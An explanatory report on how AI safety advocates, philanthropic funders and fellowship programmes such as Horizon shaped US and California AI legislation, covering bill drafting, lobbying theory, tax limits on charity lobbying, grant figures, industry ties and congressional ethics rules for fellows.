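# How fellowships, think tanks and advocacy groups carried AI safety ideas into US legislation

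## How outsiders come to write parts of a law

AI safety is the field that tries to stop advanced AI systems from causing severe harm. That harm could come from people misusing the systems, for instance to make biological weapons, or from the systems acting in ways that their developers did not intend and cannot stop. From about 2022, people in this field, hardly any of whom held elected office, made a serious effort to get their ideas into American law. Many came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, part of which prioritizes preventing catastrophes.

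AI safety ideas reached lawmakers by three main routes. Fellowships paid for specialists to work in congressional offices for a fixed term. Research institutes wrote proposals and sometimes a model bill, which is a complete legal text for a lawmaker to introduce. Advocacy groups formally backed state bills, as three of them did with California's SB 1047 in 2024. Only a member can introduce a bill in Congress or the California legislature, so all of this work depended on finding a willing member and supplying the text early enough to be included.

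### From an idea to legal text in Congress

A bill in the House of Representatives often starts in a personal office, the small group of aides who serve one member. Petersen (2023), in *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*, counted an average of 15 aides in each office, about 8 of them in Washington and the rest in the member's district. An outside group can approach these aides with a one-page memo, a list of provisions or a whole model bill. This is the group's first chance to influence the bill's wording, and probably when it has the most room to do so, since nobody has yet committed to anything.

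Committees have their own aides, who do most of the detailed work on bills. Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign*, describes technical knowledge as passing from committee staff, who prepare briefings, to personal staff, who adapt the material to their member's priorities. Outsiders reach committee staff through testimony, private meetings and comments on early drafts. Lenhart (2026), in *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About*, recalls a House investigation of competition in digital markets from her time as a congressional aide. Over 16 months, the subcommittee's staff gathered nearly 1.3 million documents, took submissions from 60 antitrust experts and interviewed more than 240 people. One group's memo has little influence on such a well-staffed inquiry, but much more on an aide who has only a week and no evidence already gathered.

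Lawyers then turn the idea into legal text. The Senate Office of the Legislative Counsel has done this work since 1919, and its House counterpart has about 50 attorneys, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Legislative Counsel* (2014). According to the House office's *Career Opportunities*, the attorney has to understand the problem, including its factual and legal setting, and then the solution that the member or committee wants, which can take long consultation with the proponent. Attorneys stay impartial about the policy and check only that the text reflects it accurately.

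The office's *Quick Guide to Legislative Drafting* (2012) lists the questions to settle: what the problem is, to whom or what the policy applies, who will carry it out, what happens if someone does not comply, when it takes effect, and how it relates to existing law. The answers make up most of the bill. An aide who also covers farming and veterans may not know the answers for AI, while a specialist who has spent a year on the subject can supply them in an afternoon.

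The drafters do not work for outsiders. In its *Welcome to the Office of the Legislative Counsel*, the House office tells members of the public who have ideas for legislation to contact their representative. A group's text therefore arrives through an aide, and the attorney may rewrite it heavily or hardly at all. No rule requires members to use the office, according to an older account it gave of its work. The office gives priority to bills that are close to a committee or floor vote, the Congressional Research Service reports, so a newcomer's idea may wait. Drafters and members have a confidential attorney-client relationship, which protects lawmakers but also means that the public record seldom shows where a sentence in a federal bill came from.

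Next the member, called the sponsor in Congress, introduces the bill. The House or Senate sends it to one or more committees, and most bills go no further. If a committee takes up the bill, its members meet to propose changes and vote, in a session called a markup. The full chamber can then amend the bill, and it can change again when the House and Senate reconcile their versions. Outsiders can supply wording for any of these amendments, usually a paragraph or two at short notice. They can also supply wording for the committee's written report on the bill, which agencies and courts may later read for guidance.

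A bill that cannot pass alone can still become law as part of a larger one. Congress passes the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defence policy, every year, and members try to attach provisions that are loosely related or unrelated to it. Irwin mentions three export control bills that could pass this way. Lenhart is scornful of the habit. She argues that Congress, with fewer specialists on hand, writes narrow and agreeable text to add to a "Christmas tree" bill, a long bill full of provisions for special interests. For an outside group with limited staff, though, a short provision finished at the right time is a realistic goal.

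### Authors and sponsors in California

The path in a state legislature is similar but shorter. According to the California State Legislature's guide, one of the 40 senators or 80 Assembly members decides to take up an idea and sends it to the Office of the Legislative Counsel. That office drafts the bill and returns it for introduction.

California's legislature uses the words "author" and "sponsor" differently from Congress, which often causes confusion. *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills* (Micheli, 2024) explains that the legislator whose name is on a California bill is its author, while the sponsor is the person or group that brought the author the idea or the language. The sponsor also does much of the campaigning. California Globe, a news site that covers the state capitol, advises sponsors on choosing the best author, assigning roles to a team and deciding whether to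 hire lobbyists. The author keeps the formal power and decides whether to carry the bill, though California Globe notes that the other 119 members and the governor can also affect its language.

A legislator can introduce a bill without knowing its subject well. When KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, asked Assembly member Ken Cooley about the complex language in his bill, he said he was "certainly not an energy expert."

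Outside groups often sponsor California bills, and sponsored bills are more likely to become law. Kroeger's *Groups as Lawmakers* (2022) uses official analyses of bills from 1993 to 2014, which listed an outside sponsor on 40% of the bills introduced and on more than 60% of those that became law. The link with passage held after Kroeger matched sponsored bills with otherwise similar unsponsored ones. This doesn't prove that sponsors cause bills to pass, since a sensible group picks ideas and authors with good prospects. The count may also be low, because the sponsor label is voluntary. KQED's *Bills Sponsored in Sacramento by Outside Groups Usually Become Law* identified 712 sponsored bills in the 2013–2014 session, and the people KQED interviewed agreed that public records understate the practice. Even so, California has an official document that often names the outside group, and Congress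 does not.

### Why offices accept the help

The simplest reason outsiders come to write parts of a law is that Congress is short of staff. Petersen's figures for House committee staff are approximate, because he took them mostly from House telephone directories, but they show a fall of almost half, from 2,233 in 1992 to 1,170 in 2023. About two-thirds of that fall came in one year, after Republicans won the House in 1994 having promised to cut committee staff by a third. The number went from 1,947 in 1994 to 1,258 in 1995 and never recovered. Personal offices, where each aide covers many subjects, lost far fewer people and now have a larger share of House staff. *Senate Staff Levels in Member, Committee, Leadership, and Other Offices, 1977-2020* (Petersen, 2020) describes the same shift from committees to personal offices in the Senate.

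Congress also stopped funding its own source of technical advice, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995. The office had given members nonpartisan studies of new technology since the 1970s. Max Moran (2026), who argues for reviving it in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, gives its studies of acid rain and the accuracy of polygraph tests as examples. Members can still get neutral advice from the Government Accountability Office and the Congressional Research Service, which have filled some of the gap.

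Several attempts to bring the office back have failed. Five House members introduced the latest bill in October 2026, and they name AI first among the technologies they say Congress is ill-equipped to handle (U.S. Representative Don Beyer, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition*, 2026). Will's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (2026) reports that the new office could employ, for up to a year, scientists and engineers on leave from universities, industry or research groups. Private fellowships already do something similar, but the office would answer to Congress. The bill specifies no funding. In November 2026, a coalition pressed congressional leaders to restart the office (R Street Institute, *Coalition Letter*, 2026).

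Few congressional aides specialise in AI. Irwin reported in October 2026 that no aide employed directly by a House member appeared to work on AI alone. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to hire the first, a fellow for the Congress that begins in January 2027. He told Irwin that in other offices, the person who handles AI also covers several other subjects. Irwin's finding excludes committee staff, who include a few AI experts. But the majority party chooses most committee staff, so some of that expertise can leave when control of the House changes. Senate aides have chatbots, but McDaniel (2026), in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off*, found that Senate rules keep them from the more advanced AI tools at the centre of the debate over regulation.

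The best evidence that a shortage of staff makes lawmakers rely on outsiders comes from the states. In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, Hertel-Fernandez found that legislators were more likely to use model bills from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group that promotes pro-business laws, when they lacked the time and resources to write their own, and especially when they also shared the group's outlook. Kroeger found that California legislators use fewer group-written bills as they gain experience. Kroeger, Alex Garlick and Paige Pellaton studied California's Proposition 140, a 1990 measure that imposed term limits and cut the legislature's budget, and concluded in 2024 that a legislature's capacity limits the influence of interest groups. The effect may well be weaker in Congress, which has far more staff than most statehouses, but there is no obvious reason to expect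 the opposite effect.

### Lobbying as a subsidy

One theory that fits these findings well centres on shared outlook. Political scientists used to explain lobbying either as a trade of campaign money for votes or as persuasion of undecided lawmakers. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) begins with three facts that fit neither account. Lobbyists spend most of their time on lawmakers who already agree with them. The money involved is oddly small. For example, a study of the 1985 farm bill implied that farm groups bought votes with only $180 in extra contributions. Legislators also readily meet with think tanks and public interest groups that have no campaign money to offer.

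They argue that lobbying mostly consists of giving legislators free help. Changing policy takes effort, and legislators' offices have little time to spare. Legislators care about many issues, some more than others, while lobbyists specialise in a few. A group can therefore give a friendly office research, political intelligence and labour, which helps the legislator get more done on a goal they both already had.

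The formal model is the one economists use for household spending. An office has a fixed amount of effort to divide between progress on one issue and progress on everything else. The combinations it can achieve form a downward-sloping budget line, and its preferences determine which point it picks. A subsidy moves the line without changing the preferences, whereas persuasion would change the preferences themselves.

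Suppose an office has 100 staff hours a week and spends 20 of them on AI. A group saves it 10 hours by writing a speech on AI that the member was going to give anyway. The office now has the equivalent of 110 hours, and if it divides them in the same proportion as before, it spends 22 on AI, only 2 more than it did without the group's help. In an office that already spends 80 hours on AI, the same help adds 8. A group therefore does best to help the offices that already spend the most time on its cause.

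Hall and Deardorff think most lobbying works more like a matching grant, where the recipient has to contribute something to get the benefit. A good idea for an amendment is useless until an aide drops other work to develop it. This kind of help makes progress on the lobbyist's subject easier relative to others, so the office shifts towards that subject, sometimes at the expense of the rest.

They derive eleven hypotheses from this. Lobbyists will help allies, especially the strongest ones, leave opponents alone and seldom bother with the uncommitted. They will favour productive offices, such as those of committee leaders, who have better staff and more control of the agenda. Public interest groups will get access without campaign money. Lobbyists will try persuasion only when a legislator has weak views, a public vote is coming and the result is in doubt.

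In AI safety, one would expect fellows to work mainly for members who are already interested in AI, and to achieve the most on committees. Sympathetic offices would read research institutes' text even if the institutes gave no money to campaigns. A group that wanted to sponsor a California bill would choose an effective legislator who already supported the idea as its author, rather than one who had doubts, and would then turn to persuasion and public pressure as a close vote approached.

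Fellows fit the theory less well than lobbyists do. An office that can assign a fellow to anything may spend much of the donated time on other subjects, though it cannot so easily divert a fellow who works only on AI. The theory also assumes that legislators can tell what a group wants, because groups testify, publish and take positions in public. That assumption needs checking when an outside organisation pays an aide who works inside the office.

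Hall and Deardorff offered a model and predictions but left the testing to others. *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, a later study of three state legislatures, fits their predictions. It found no sign that lobbying bought committee members' votes, but lobbying strongly predicted which bills reached the agenda. If influence works this way, voting records are poor evidence of it. Better evidence is whether a member introduced a bill at all, how detailed it was and whose wording it used. Even then, an ally might have done much the same without help, and we can't observe what would have happened.

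The theory also implies that causes that can pay for help get more of Congress's attention than those that cannot, even though lawmakers who accept help from people they agree with have done nothing corrupt. As Hall and Deardorff put it, "Representation is compromised without individual representatives being compromised." This applies equally to a philanthropist's grantees and to the AI companies, which can subsidise their own allies.

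### The ideas on offer

AI safety groups mostly brought lawmakers ready-made answers to the drafters' questions. To define whom a law covers, they usually proposed a compute threshold, which is an amount of computation used to train a model, such as 10^26 arithmetic operations, above which a legal duty applies. The threshold is meant to cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and exclude smaller projects.

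Several ideas concern what a developer must do. A safety framework is a developer's written plan for testing models for severe risks and acting on the results. Incident reporting requires developers to tell the government when something dangerous happens. Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would require frontier companies to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches.

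Other provisions help show whether developers comply. In a third-party audit, an outside body checks whether a developer follows its safety framework or the law. Whistleblower protection forbids companies from punishing workers who report dangers or violations.

Licensing is the strictest approach, because a company must get the government's permission before it trains or releases certain models. Licensing also requires an agency with enough experts to judge each application, whereas a state needs very few staff to make developers publish a safety framework.

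## Who pays, and what tax law lets the money do

Much of the money behind these fellowships and institutes comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, a former *Wall Street Journal* reporter. Coacci (2025), in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*, estimates that they hold about $10 billion and have put another $10 billion into Good Ventures, the foundation they started in 2011. Good Ventures has no staff, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Its partner Open Philanthropy, which the couple also co-founded, finds and recommends grants, and Good Ventures usually pays for them, so the same grant often appears under both names.

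Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, partly to attract donors other than Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had directed more than $100 million from such donors in 2024 and had already directed more than twice that in 2025. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that most of this outside money went to global health. Coefficient's AI grants therefore probably still depend heavily on Good Ventures.

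### The main grants

Politico published the best-known account of this funding, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, in October 2023. Several of its figures match the grantmaker's records, but two do not.

Politico reported that Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of what became the Horizon fellows, who work on AI and biosecurity policy. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* puts the exact sum at $2,869,940 for 15 fellows. That averages about $191,000 per fellow, including money for host organisations and programme costs. Only two of the 15 worked in Congress, one for Senator Martin Heinrich and one for a Senate Commerce subcommittee. Three went to federal agencies and ten to think tanks and other nonprofits.

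The largest grants went to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University* records $55 million over five years, starting in January 2019. Politico and The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, both reported a second large grant, of $42 million, in 2021, but Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists $38.92 million over three years. The larger figure may include other support, but neither newspaper breaks it down.

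Politico reported that RAND, a large policy research institute, received $10 million for biosecurity in May 2023, less than the $14 million Open Philanthropy later listed. Both give $5.5 million for a grant a month earlier, but they describe it differently. Politico called it money to research "potential risks from advanced AI", which is the name of an Open Philanthropy focus area. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* says that RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend it as he chose, and that he put it into a research fund and a programme to train people in technology policy.

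The table adds later grants. Two of these entries come from sites that compile grant data. Granted AI uses tax filings, and Longterm Wiki's *RAND* (2026) copies the grantmaker's database.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Stated purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2019 | CSET | $55 million | Launch of the think tank | Open Philanthropy |
| Aug 2021 | CSET | $38.92 million | General support | Good Ventures |
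| Jan 2022 | First fellowship group | $2.87 million | Training, mentorship and full-time policy posts | Good Ventures |
| Late 2022 | Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million | None reported | Politico |
| Apr 2023 | RAND | $5.5 million | Policy training and a research fund | Good Ventures |
| May 2023 | RAND | $14 million | Biosecurity research and training | Open Philanthropy |
| 2023 | Horizon Institute | $11.8 million | General support | Granted AI |
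| Oct 2023 | RAND | $10.5 million | Policy training, graduate school, China research, research fund | Good Ventures |
| Apr 2024 | RAND | $2.5 million | Policy training and a research fund | Good Ventures |
| After July 2024 | RAND | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2025 | RAND | $2.5 million | Same programmes as in October 2023 | Good Ventures |
| Sept 2025 | RAND | $10 million | AI evaluation and testing | Longterm Wiki |

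The RAND grants in the table add up to $51 million, nearly as much as the grant that launched CSET. Other donors gave CSET far less. For example, CSET announced a grant of $5 million over five years from the Hewlett Foundation for work on cybersecurity and AI.

Horizon's later funding is harder to trace. In 2023 an Open Philanthropy spokesman would not tell Politico how much it had spent on the fellows since the first grant. Tax filings show the $11.8 million from Good Ventures that year, but they reveal much less about the sources of the 2024 money. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both are charities that manage donor-advised funds. A donor pays into an account at the charity, takes the tax deduction and later recommends grants, which the charity makes in its own name. The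 filings do not name the donors, and they list the purpose of the $7.5 million as "health". Some of this money may well have come from people with no link to Moskovitz, since Founders Pledge, which advises donors, recommends Horizon.

The field has grown quickly. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that Coefficient Giving gave $409 million in 2025 and expects it to give $1 billion in 2026. The next largest donors in 2025 were Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to wealthy donors, at $60 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, at $35 million. These totals cover much besides policy work, including laboratory research.

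For years the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered groups money that did not come from Moskovitz and Tuna. Its founding donor, Jaan Tallinn, has a legislative agenda that includes liability laws, speed limits on AI development and off-switches. But Moskovitz became its second donor in 2026 and is paying $29 million of the $63 million in that year's main round, so the fund is now less independent of his money.

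### What counts as lobbying

Most recipients are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. They pay no income tax on their charitable work, and donors can deduct their gifts. In exchange, they may not campaign for or against candidates, and lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of what they do. The statute doesn't define "substantial", but a charity that wants a clear limit can choose the expenditure test in section 501(h), which caps lobbying spending in dollars.

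Under that test, a charity lobbies directly when it tells a legislator or an aide its view of specific legislation. It engages in grassroots lobbying when it gives the public its view of such legislation and urges people to contact their legislators. Specific legislation includes proposals that nobody has introduced, so a think tank is lobbying when it sends an aide a model bill and urges the member to introduce it.

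Much useful work falls outside this definition of lobbying. A charity can publish a paper arguing that AI developers need outside audits, as long as the paper does not promote a specific legislative proposal. It can also publish a report that favours a particular bill, if the report covers the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to make up their own minds and does not directly urge them to contact legislators. Commenting on an agency's proposed rule is not lobbying under this definition either.

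Charities can also give technical advice to a committee that asks for it in writing, and helping the committee write a bill this way may use none of their lobbying allowance. A request from one member's office doesn't qualify, so giving that office the same help may use some of the allowance.

Fellowships don't fit the definition of lobbying neatly. An organisation that pays a fellow's salary is not itself telling a legislator what to think of a bill, and the host office directs the fellow's work. That reasoning would be much weaker if the organisation told the fellow which provisions to promote.

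### How much a charity can spend

A charity that has chosen the expenditure test and spends $6 million a year on its charitable work may spend up to $450,000 of that, or 7.5%, on lobbying. The limit is the sum of 20% of the first $500,000 ($100,000), 15% of the next $500,000 ($75,000), 10% of the next $500,000 ($50,000) and 5% of the remaining $4.5 million ($225,000). No more than a quarter of the limit, $112,500, can go to grassroots lobbying.

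If the charity spends $600,000 on direct lobbying instead, it owes a 25% tax on the extra $150,000, or $37,500. It normally loses its tax exemption only if its lobbying over four years exceeds 150% of its combined limits for those years, which is $2.7 million if its budget stays steady. At $600,000 a year, it would spend $2.4 million over four years, so it would pay the tax each year but keep its exemption. At $700,000 a year, it would spend $2.8 million and lose the exemption.

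A charity that spends $17 million a year reaches the maximum lobbying limit of $1 million, so a charity with a budget of $100 million can spend no more on lobbying.

The rules are much stricter for a private foundation such as Good Ventures, which gets its money from one or a few donors. It cannot use the expenditure test, and a tax in practice bans it from lobbying or earmarking grants for lobbying. The foundation owes 20% of the amount spent, and a further 100% if it does not correct the mistake.

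A foundation can still support charities that lobby. It can give a charity general support, which the charity may spend on lobbying up to its own limit, as long as the two have not agreed to use the grant for lobbying. It can also fund the parts of a project that aren't lobbying. If a $500,000 project includes $100,000 of lobbying, the foundation can give up to $400,000. General support is especially useful to a group that does both research and lobbying, because the group decides how to divide the money.

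### Why groups come in pairs

A group that wants to lobby heavily can register as a social welfare organisation under section 501(c)(4). It can then spend without limit on lobbying that serves its mission, and can do some election work as long as that is not its main activity. However, donors cannot deduct their gifts. If a deduction is worth 35% to a donor, a $1 million gift to a charity costs $650,000 after tax, while the same gift to a 501(c)(4) group costs the full $1 million. A 501(c)(4) group generally doesn't have to name its donors publicly.

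Many causes therefore have two organisations. The Center for AI Safety is a research charity in San Francisco that organised the May 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Its 501(c)(4) partner, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, co-sponsored California's SB 1047. Campaigning for a bill is lobbying, so the charity in the example above could spend only $450,000 a year on it without paying tax, whereas an action fund could spend everything it raised.

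The two organisations can share staff and an office if they keep separate accounts and each pays its own share. Money the charity gives the action fund for lobbying still counts against the charity's own lobbying limit. A private foundation cannot pay for that lobbying. The action fund has to find donors willing to give without a tax deduction, and there are far fewer of them than donors who will fund research.

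Open Philanthropy also had an action fund, which gave Horizon $100,000 in 2022, according to Grantable. Moskovitz and Tuna could also give their own money directly to lobbying groups. Tax law makes it harder and more expensive for donors like them to fund lobbying, but it does not stop them.

### The dispute over research and advocacy

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, thinks the funders badly misjudged the balance between research and advocacy. In a 2025 series of posts, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, he estimated that the field had three researchers for every advocate and argued that the ratio should be reversed. He put the number of full-time AI governance advocates in the United States at fewer than 60, which would imply fewer than about 180 researchers.

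He sees AI developers' bad private incentives as the central problem. Researchers already understand those incentives fairly well, he argues, and changing them takes political effort against people who will resist. Academic papers can help, but only indirectly. They inform policy specialists, who advise the people drafting a bill, who then give it to advocates to promote on Capitol Hill. Much of the papers' effect is lost along the way. Many good proposals are "orphaned" because nobody has worked out the details and no one in politics is championing them.

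Green-Lowe blames this partly on who makes the grants. He says the major funders mostly employ academic researchers, who are less likely to see the value of political work. He also says the funders judge applications too informally. He wants them to hire people with experience in politics and in mainstream philanthropy.

He had an obvious interest in the outcome. The first post in the series was partly an appeal for donations to his own group, which soon afterwards ran out of money and closed. In its account of the closure, the group admits to internal mistakes, including in hiring, but also blames funders for setting too high a bar for advocacy.

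One reader replied that other groups may have done the job better for the money. Green-Lowe answered that donors had eventually told his group much the same thing, but "couldn't or wouldn't say" which effects were cheaper elsewhere or how they had measured them. Others questioned the laws themselves. One suggested that strict rules would push investment towards countries with lighter ones, even if no company moved. Another agreed but thought this irrelevant, because a company can escape American rules only by giving up business in America.

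*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a later post on the same side, estimates that there are about 3.6 researchers per advocate. It criticizes funders for considering a second group redundant if it makes the same case as the first, since people usually need to hear an argument many times before they accept it.

The ratio of researchers to advocates proves little. A think tank researcher who spends half the week briefing aides could be counted as either, and a fellow in a Senate office is neither. If Hall and Deardorff are right that lobbying is mostly free help for busy legislators who are already allies, then a researcher who answers a drafter's question may do more for a bill than another advocate would. The orphaned proposals are better evidence for Green-Lowe's view, because even excellent research can't help an office that never receives it.

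Tax law is part of the explanation, along with grantmakers' backgrounds, because a foundation can pay for research freely but cannot earmark money for lobbying. Even charities that can lobby have had trouble with policy-related grants. Manifund reports that when the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller AI safety funder, closed in August 2026, its outgoing managers cited friction over such grants as one of the reasons.

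### Ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

Open Philanthropy and its main donors also had financial and personal ties to two of the companies that new AI laws would cover. Politico reported most of the ties up to 2023. In 2016 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company. The next year Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, which its spokesman described as support for safety work and "not an equity investment". Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy when it made that grant, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, according to Fortune (2025).

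Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. By October 2023, Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, was one of Anthropic's four directors. Open Philanthropy said he had no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once roomed with her brother Dario, its chief executive. RAND's Matheny had just joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board.

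Critics called these ties a conflict of interest, and several have since ended or changed. Matheny left the trust in December 2023 and Muehlhauser left the board in 2024. Karnofsky, however, was working for Anthropic by February 2025. Moskovitz promised in 2023 to put any returns from his investment in the company back into philanthropy, and by November 2025 he and Tuna had moved a $500 million stake into a nonprofit vehicle, Coacci reports.

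In October 2026, Coefficient Giving went further and said that by default, neither it nor Good Ventures would keep a stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. They will give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that they have no financial reason to favour a company when they fund work on AI policy. According to Manifund, Coefficient expects to have made hundreds of millions of dollars of such investments by the end of 2027.

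That rule does not cover shares that other donors own, and there may soon be many such donors. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, says the founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares is worth $112 billion. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their stock until spring 2027. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic executives. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation."

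TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points to a further problem. If money from AI shares pays for independent scrutiny of AI companies, a fall in those shares would cut the budget just when the scrutiny might matter most. Coefficient has some protection because most of Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune came from Facebook. A few funders avoid AI money altogether. The Astralis Foundation, which expects to raise about $100 million in 2026, refuses donations from the major AI companies and their employees.

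## Fellowships that place specialists in congressional offices

The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs the fellowship with the closest ties to AI safety donors. It recruits specialists in AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies, trains them, and pays them to work in Congress, federal agencies or think tanks for up to two years. Two older programmes, TechCongress and the fellowships of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), also put scientists and engineers in congressional offices.

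### From application to a job in Congress

Applications for Horizon's 2027 group closed on 30 August 2026. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* reprints Horizon's call. Applicants answer written questions, do interviews, provide references and complete a short paid work test. Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November. It looks for people who know a technology well and does not require policy experience. Earlier fellows include engineers, historians, lawyers and doctors.

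Applicants to Horizon choose between placements in Congress, the executive branch and think tanks. Junior fellows, who typically have less than three years of full-time work experience and no PhD, can only go to think tanks, so Horizon's congressional fellows usually have a few years' work experience or a PhD, though they may not have worked in government.

Training runs from January to March and is remote and part-time, so fellows can keep their jobs. It lasts ten weeks, according to the version of the call on a Rutgers careers site. Fellows learn how the federal government works and practise writing memos and analysing policy. They then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people who work on technology policy. Those contacts may well be as useful as the lessons for someone coming from a laboratory.

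Fellows look for a host in April and May. They decide which offices to approach, and Horizon makes introductions, comments on their applications and prepares them for interviews. Horizon says that most fellows get several offers and nearly all find a place. Its co-founder Remco Zwetsloot told Politico that Horizon does not direct fellows to particular offices, but it still has some influence over placements because it chooses the candidates and makes the introductions. The office also has to want the fellow, so fellows are more likely to join members who already care about AI, as Hall and Deardorff's theory would predict.

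Horizon starts paying the fellow's salary when the placement begins, usually in the summer. The host directs all the fellow's work. A placement lasts 12 months and can be renewed once. Many fellows then stay in government, sometimes in the same office. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee told Politico in 2023 that the committee had hired its Horizon fellow full-time.

The call does not specify the size of the 2027 group. The first group had 15 fellows. Horizon counted more than 85 current and former fellows in its 2025 call and more than 100 in its 2026 call, so it probably still adds about 15 a year. Horizon says over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time policy or government jobs.

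These are all Horizon's own figures. Founders Pledge, the donor adviser that recommends Horizon, reported when the total was just over 50 that every fellow who had finished was still in policy or public service. Several fellows it interviewed felt that the programme had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service, but Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence. People who apply for a policy fellowship already want to work in policy, and some of them would have found a way in without Horizon, but the 90% figure can't show how many.

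### What a placement costs

Fellows in the 2027 group will earn $130,000 a year, up from $113,000 in the previous call for applications. A new senior level, for people with about 12 or more years' experience, will pay at least $190,000. All fellows will also get $17,000 in place of benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington.

A year in a congressional office therefore costs Horizon up to $153,000 in direct payments for a fellow, and about $213,000 or more for a senior fellow who claims the full moving allowance. Horizon also pays for recruitment, training and its own staff. Open Philanthropy's grant for the first group averaged about $191,000 per fellow, including programme costs, so $200,000 is a reasonable guess for the full cost of a year's placement today. A second year would nearly double that cost. The host office gets a full-time specialist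 without paying their salary.

### TechCongress and the AAAS

TechCongress also funds its fellows with money from outside Congress. Its 2026 group, the 16th, has 15 technologists, ten in personal offices and five on committees, according to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*. Eight work for Democrats and six for Republicans. The remaining fellow works for the House Appropriations Committee, and the announcement does not list a party for that placement.

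The list of past hosts on the TechCongress website, which covers a longer period, includes 14 Democratic and 13 Republican senators, but 11 Democratic House members and only four Republican ones. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Horizon had more than 85 current and former fellows by then, so most of them must have worked outside Congress.

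The AAAS has placed fellows since 1973, mostly as an intermediary. More than 30 partner organisations, many of them scientific societies, choose and pay their own fellows, and the AAAS helps the fellows find offices. This description comes from *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, an investigation by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO). POGO counted 230 Senate and 106 House placements in the AAAS directory for 2008 to 2018, but did not divide them by party. The AAAS has also run a separate group of AI fellows with substantial support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia.

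The programmes therefore differ most in who does the screening. Horizon picks all of its own fellows. It says it does not screen them for belief in long-term AI risks, although a 2022 Open Philanthropy document said the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. In the AAAS programme, dozens of partner organisations choose the fellows, and some of them lobby for a profession or an industry. A funder's outlook can influence selection in both programmes, but one donor's outlook has less effect when 30 partners share the choice.

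Horizon and TechCongress have placed fellows in many of the same offices. Politico reported in 2023 that Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds, Todd Young and Richard Blumenthal each had a Horizon fellow, and all four are on TechCongress's list of hosts. Rounds has a TechCongress fellow again in 2026. An office that keeps taking technology fellows from different funders probably wanted the help before any of them offered it.

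### What the ethics rules allow

Both chambers ban private subsidies for official work and allow outside-funded fellows only as an exception. The House adopted its ban in 1977, after a commission concluded that private money should not pay for its official business. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) explains that the ban also covers donated labour. The exception is for programmes that mainly educate the participant rather than help the office, and that give no undue advantage to special interests.

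A House office must not give a fellow duties that would benefit the sponsoring organisation, directly or indirectly, except by broadening the fellow's knowledge. In the manual's example, a scientist may spend a year with the Science Committee while her drug company keeps paying her, if she does not work on legislation that will directly benefit the company. Members can choose their fellows, but they cannot raise money for a programme that places fellows in their own offices.

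The manual defines a fellow as someone on a mid-career programme who still receives their usual pay from their employer. That fits an employee on loan better than a Horizon fellow, whose Horizon salary starts with the placement. But another example in the manual allows an educational programme to pay a visiting fellow a stipend, so the difference probably matters little.

The House holds members responsible for violations, because it technically cannot enforce its rules against people it doesn't employ. In the mid-1990s, the ethics committee found that a volunteer who informally advised Representative Newt Gingrich had broken its guidelines, because the advice was not part of a clearly defined educational programme. An established fellowship with its own training would meet that requirement more easily.

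In the Senate, the supervising senator decides whether a programme is primarily educational. Under the Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts*, a fellow funded primarily by a single company, individual or industry may not work on issues related to that funder's interest.

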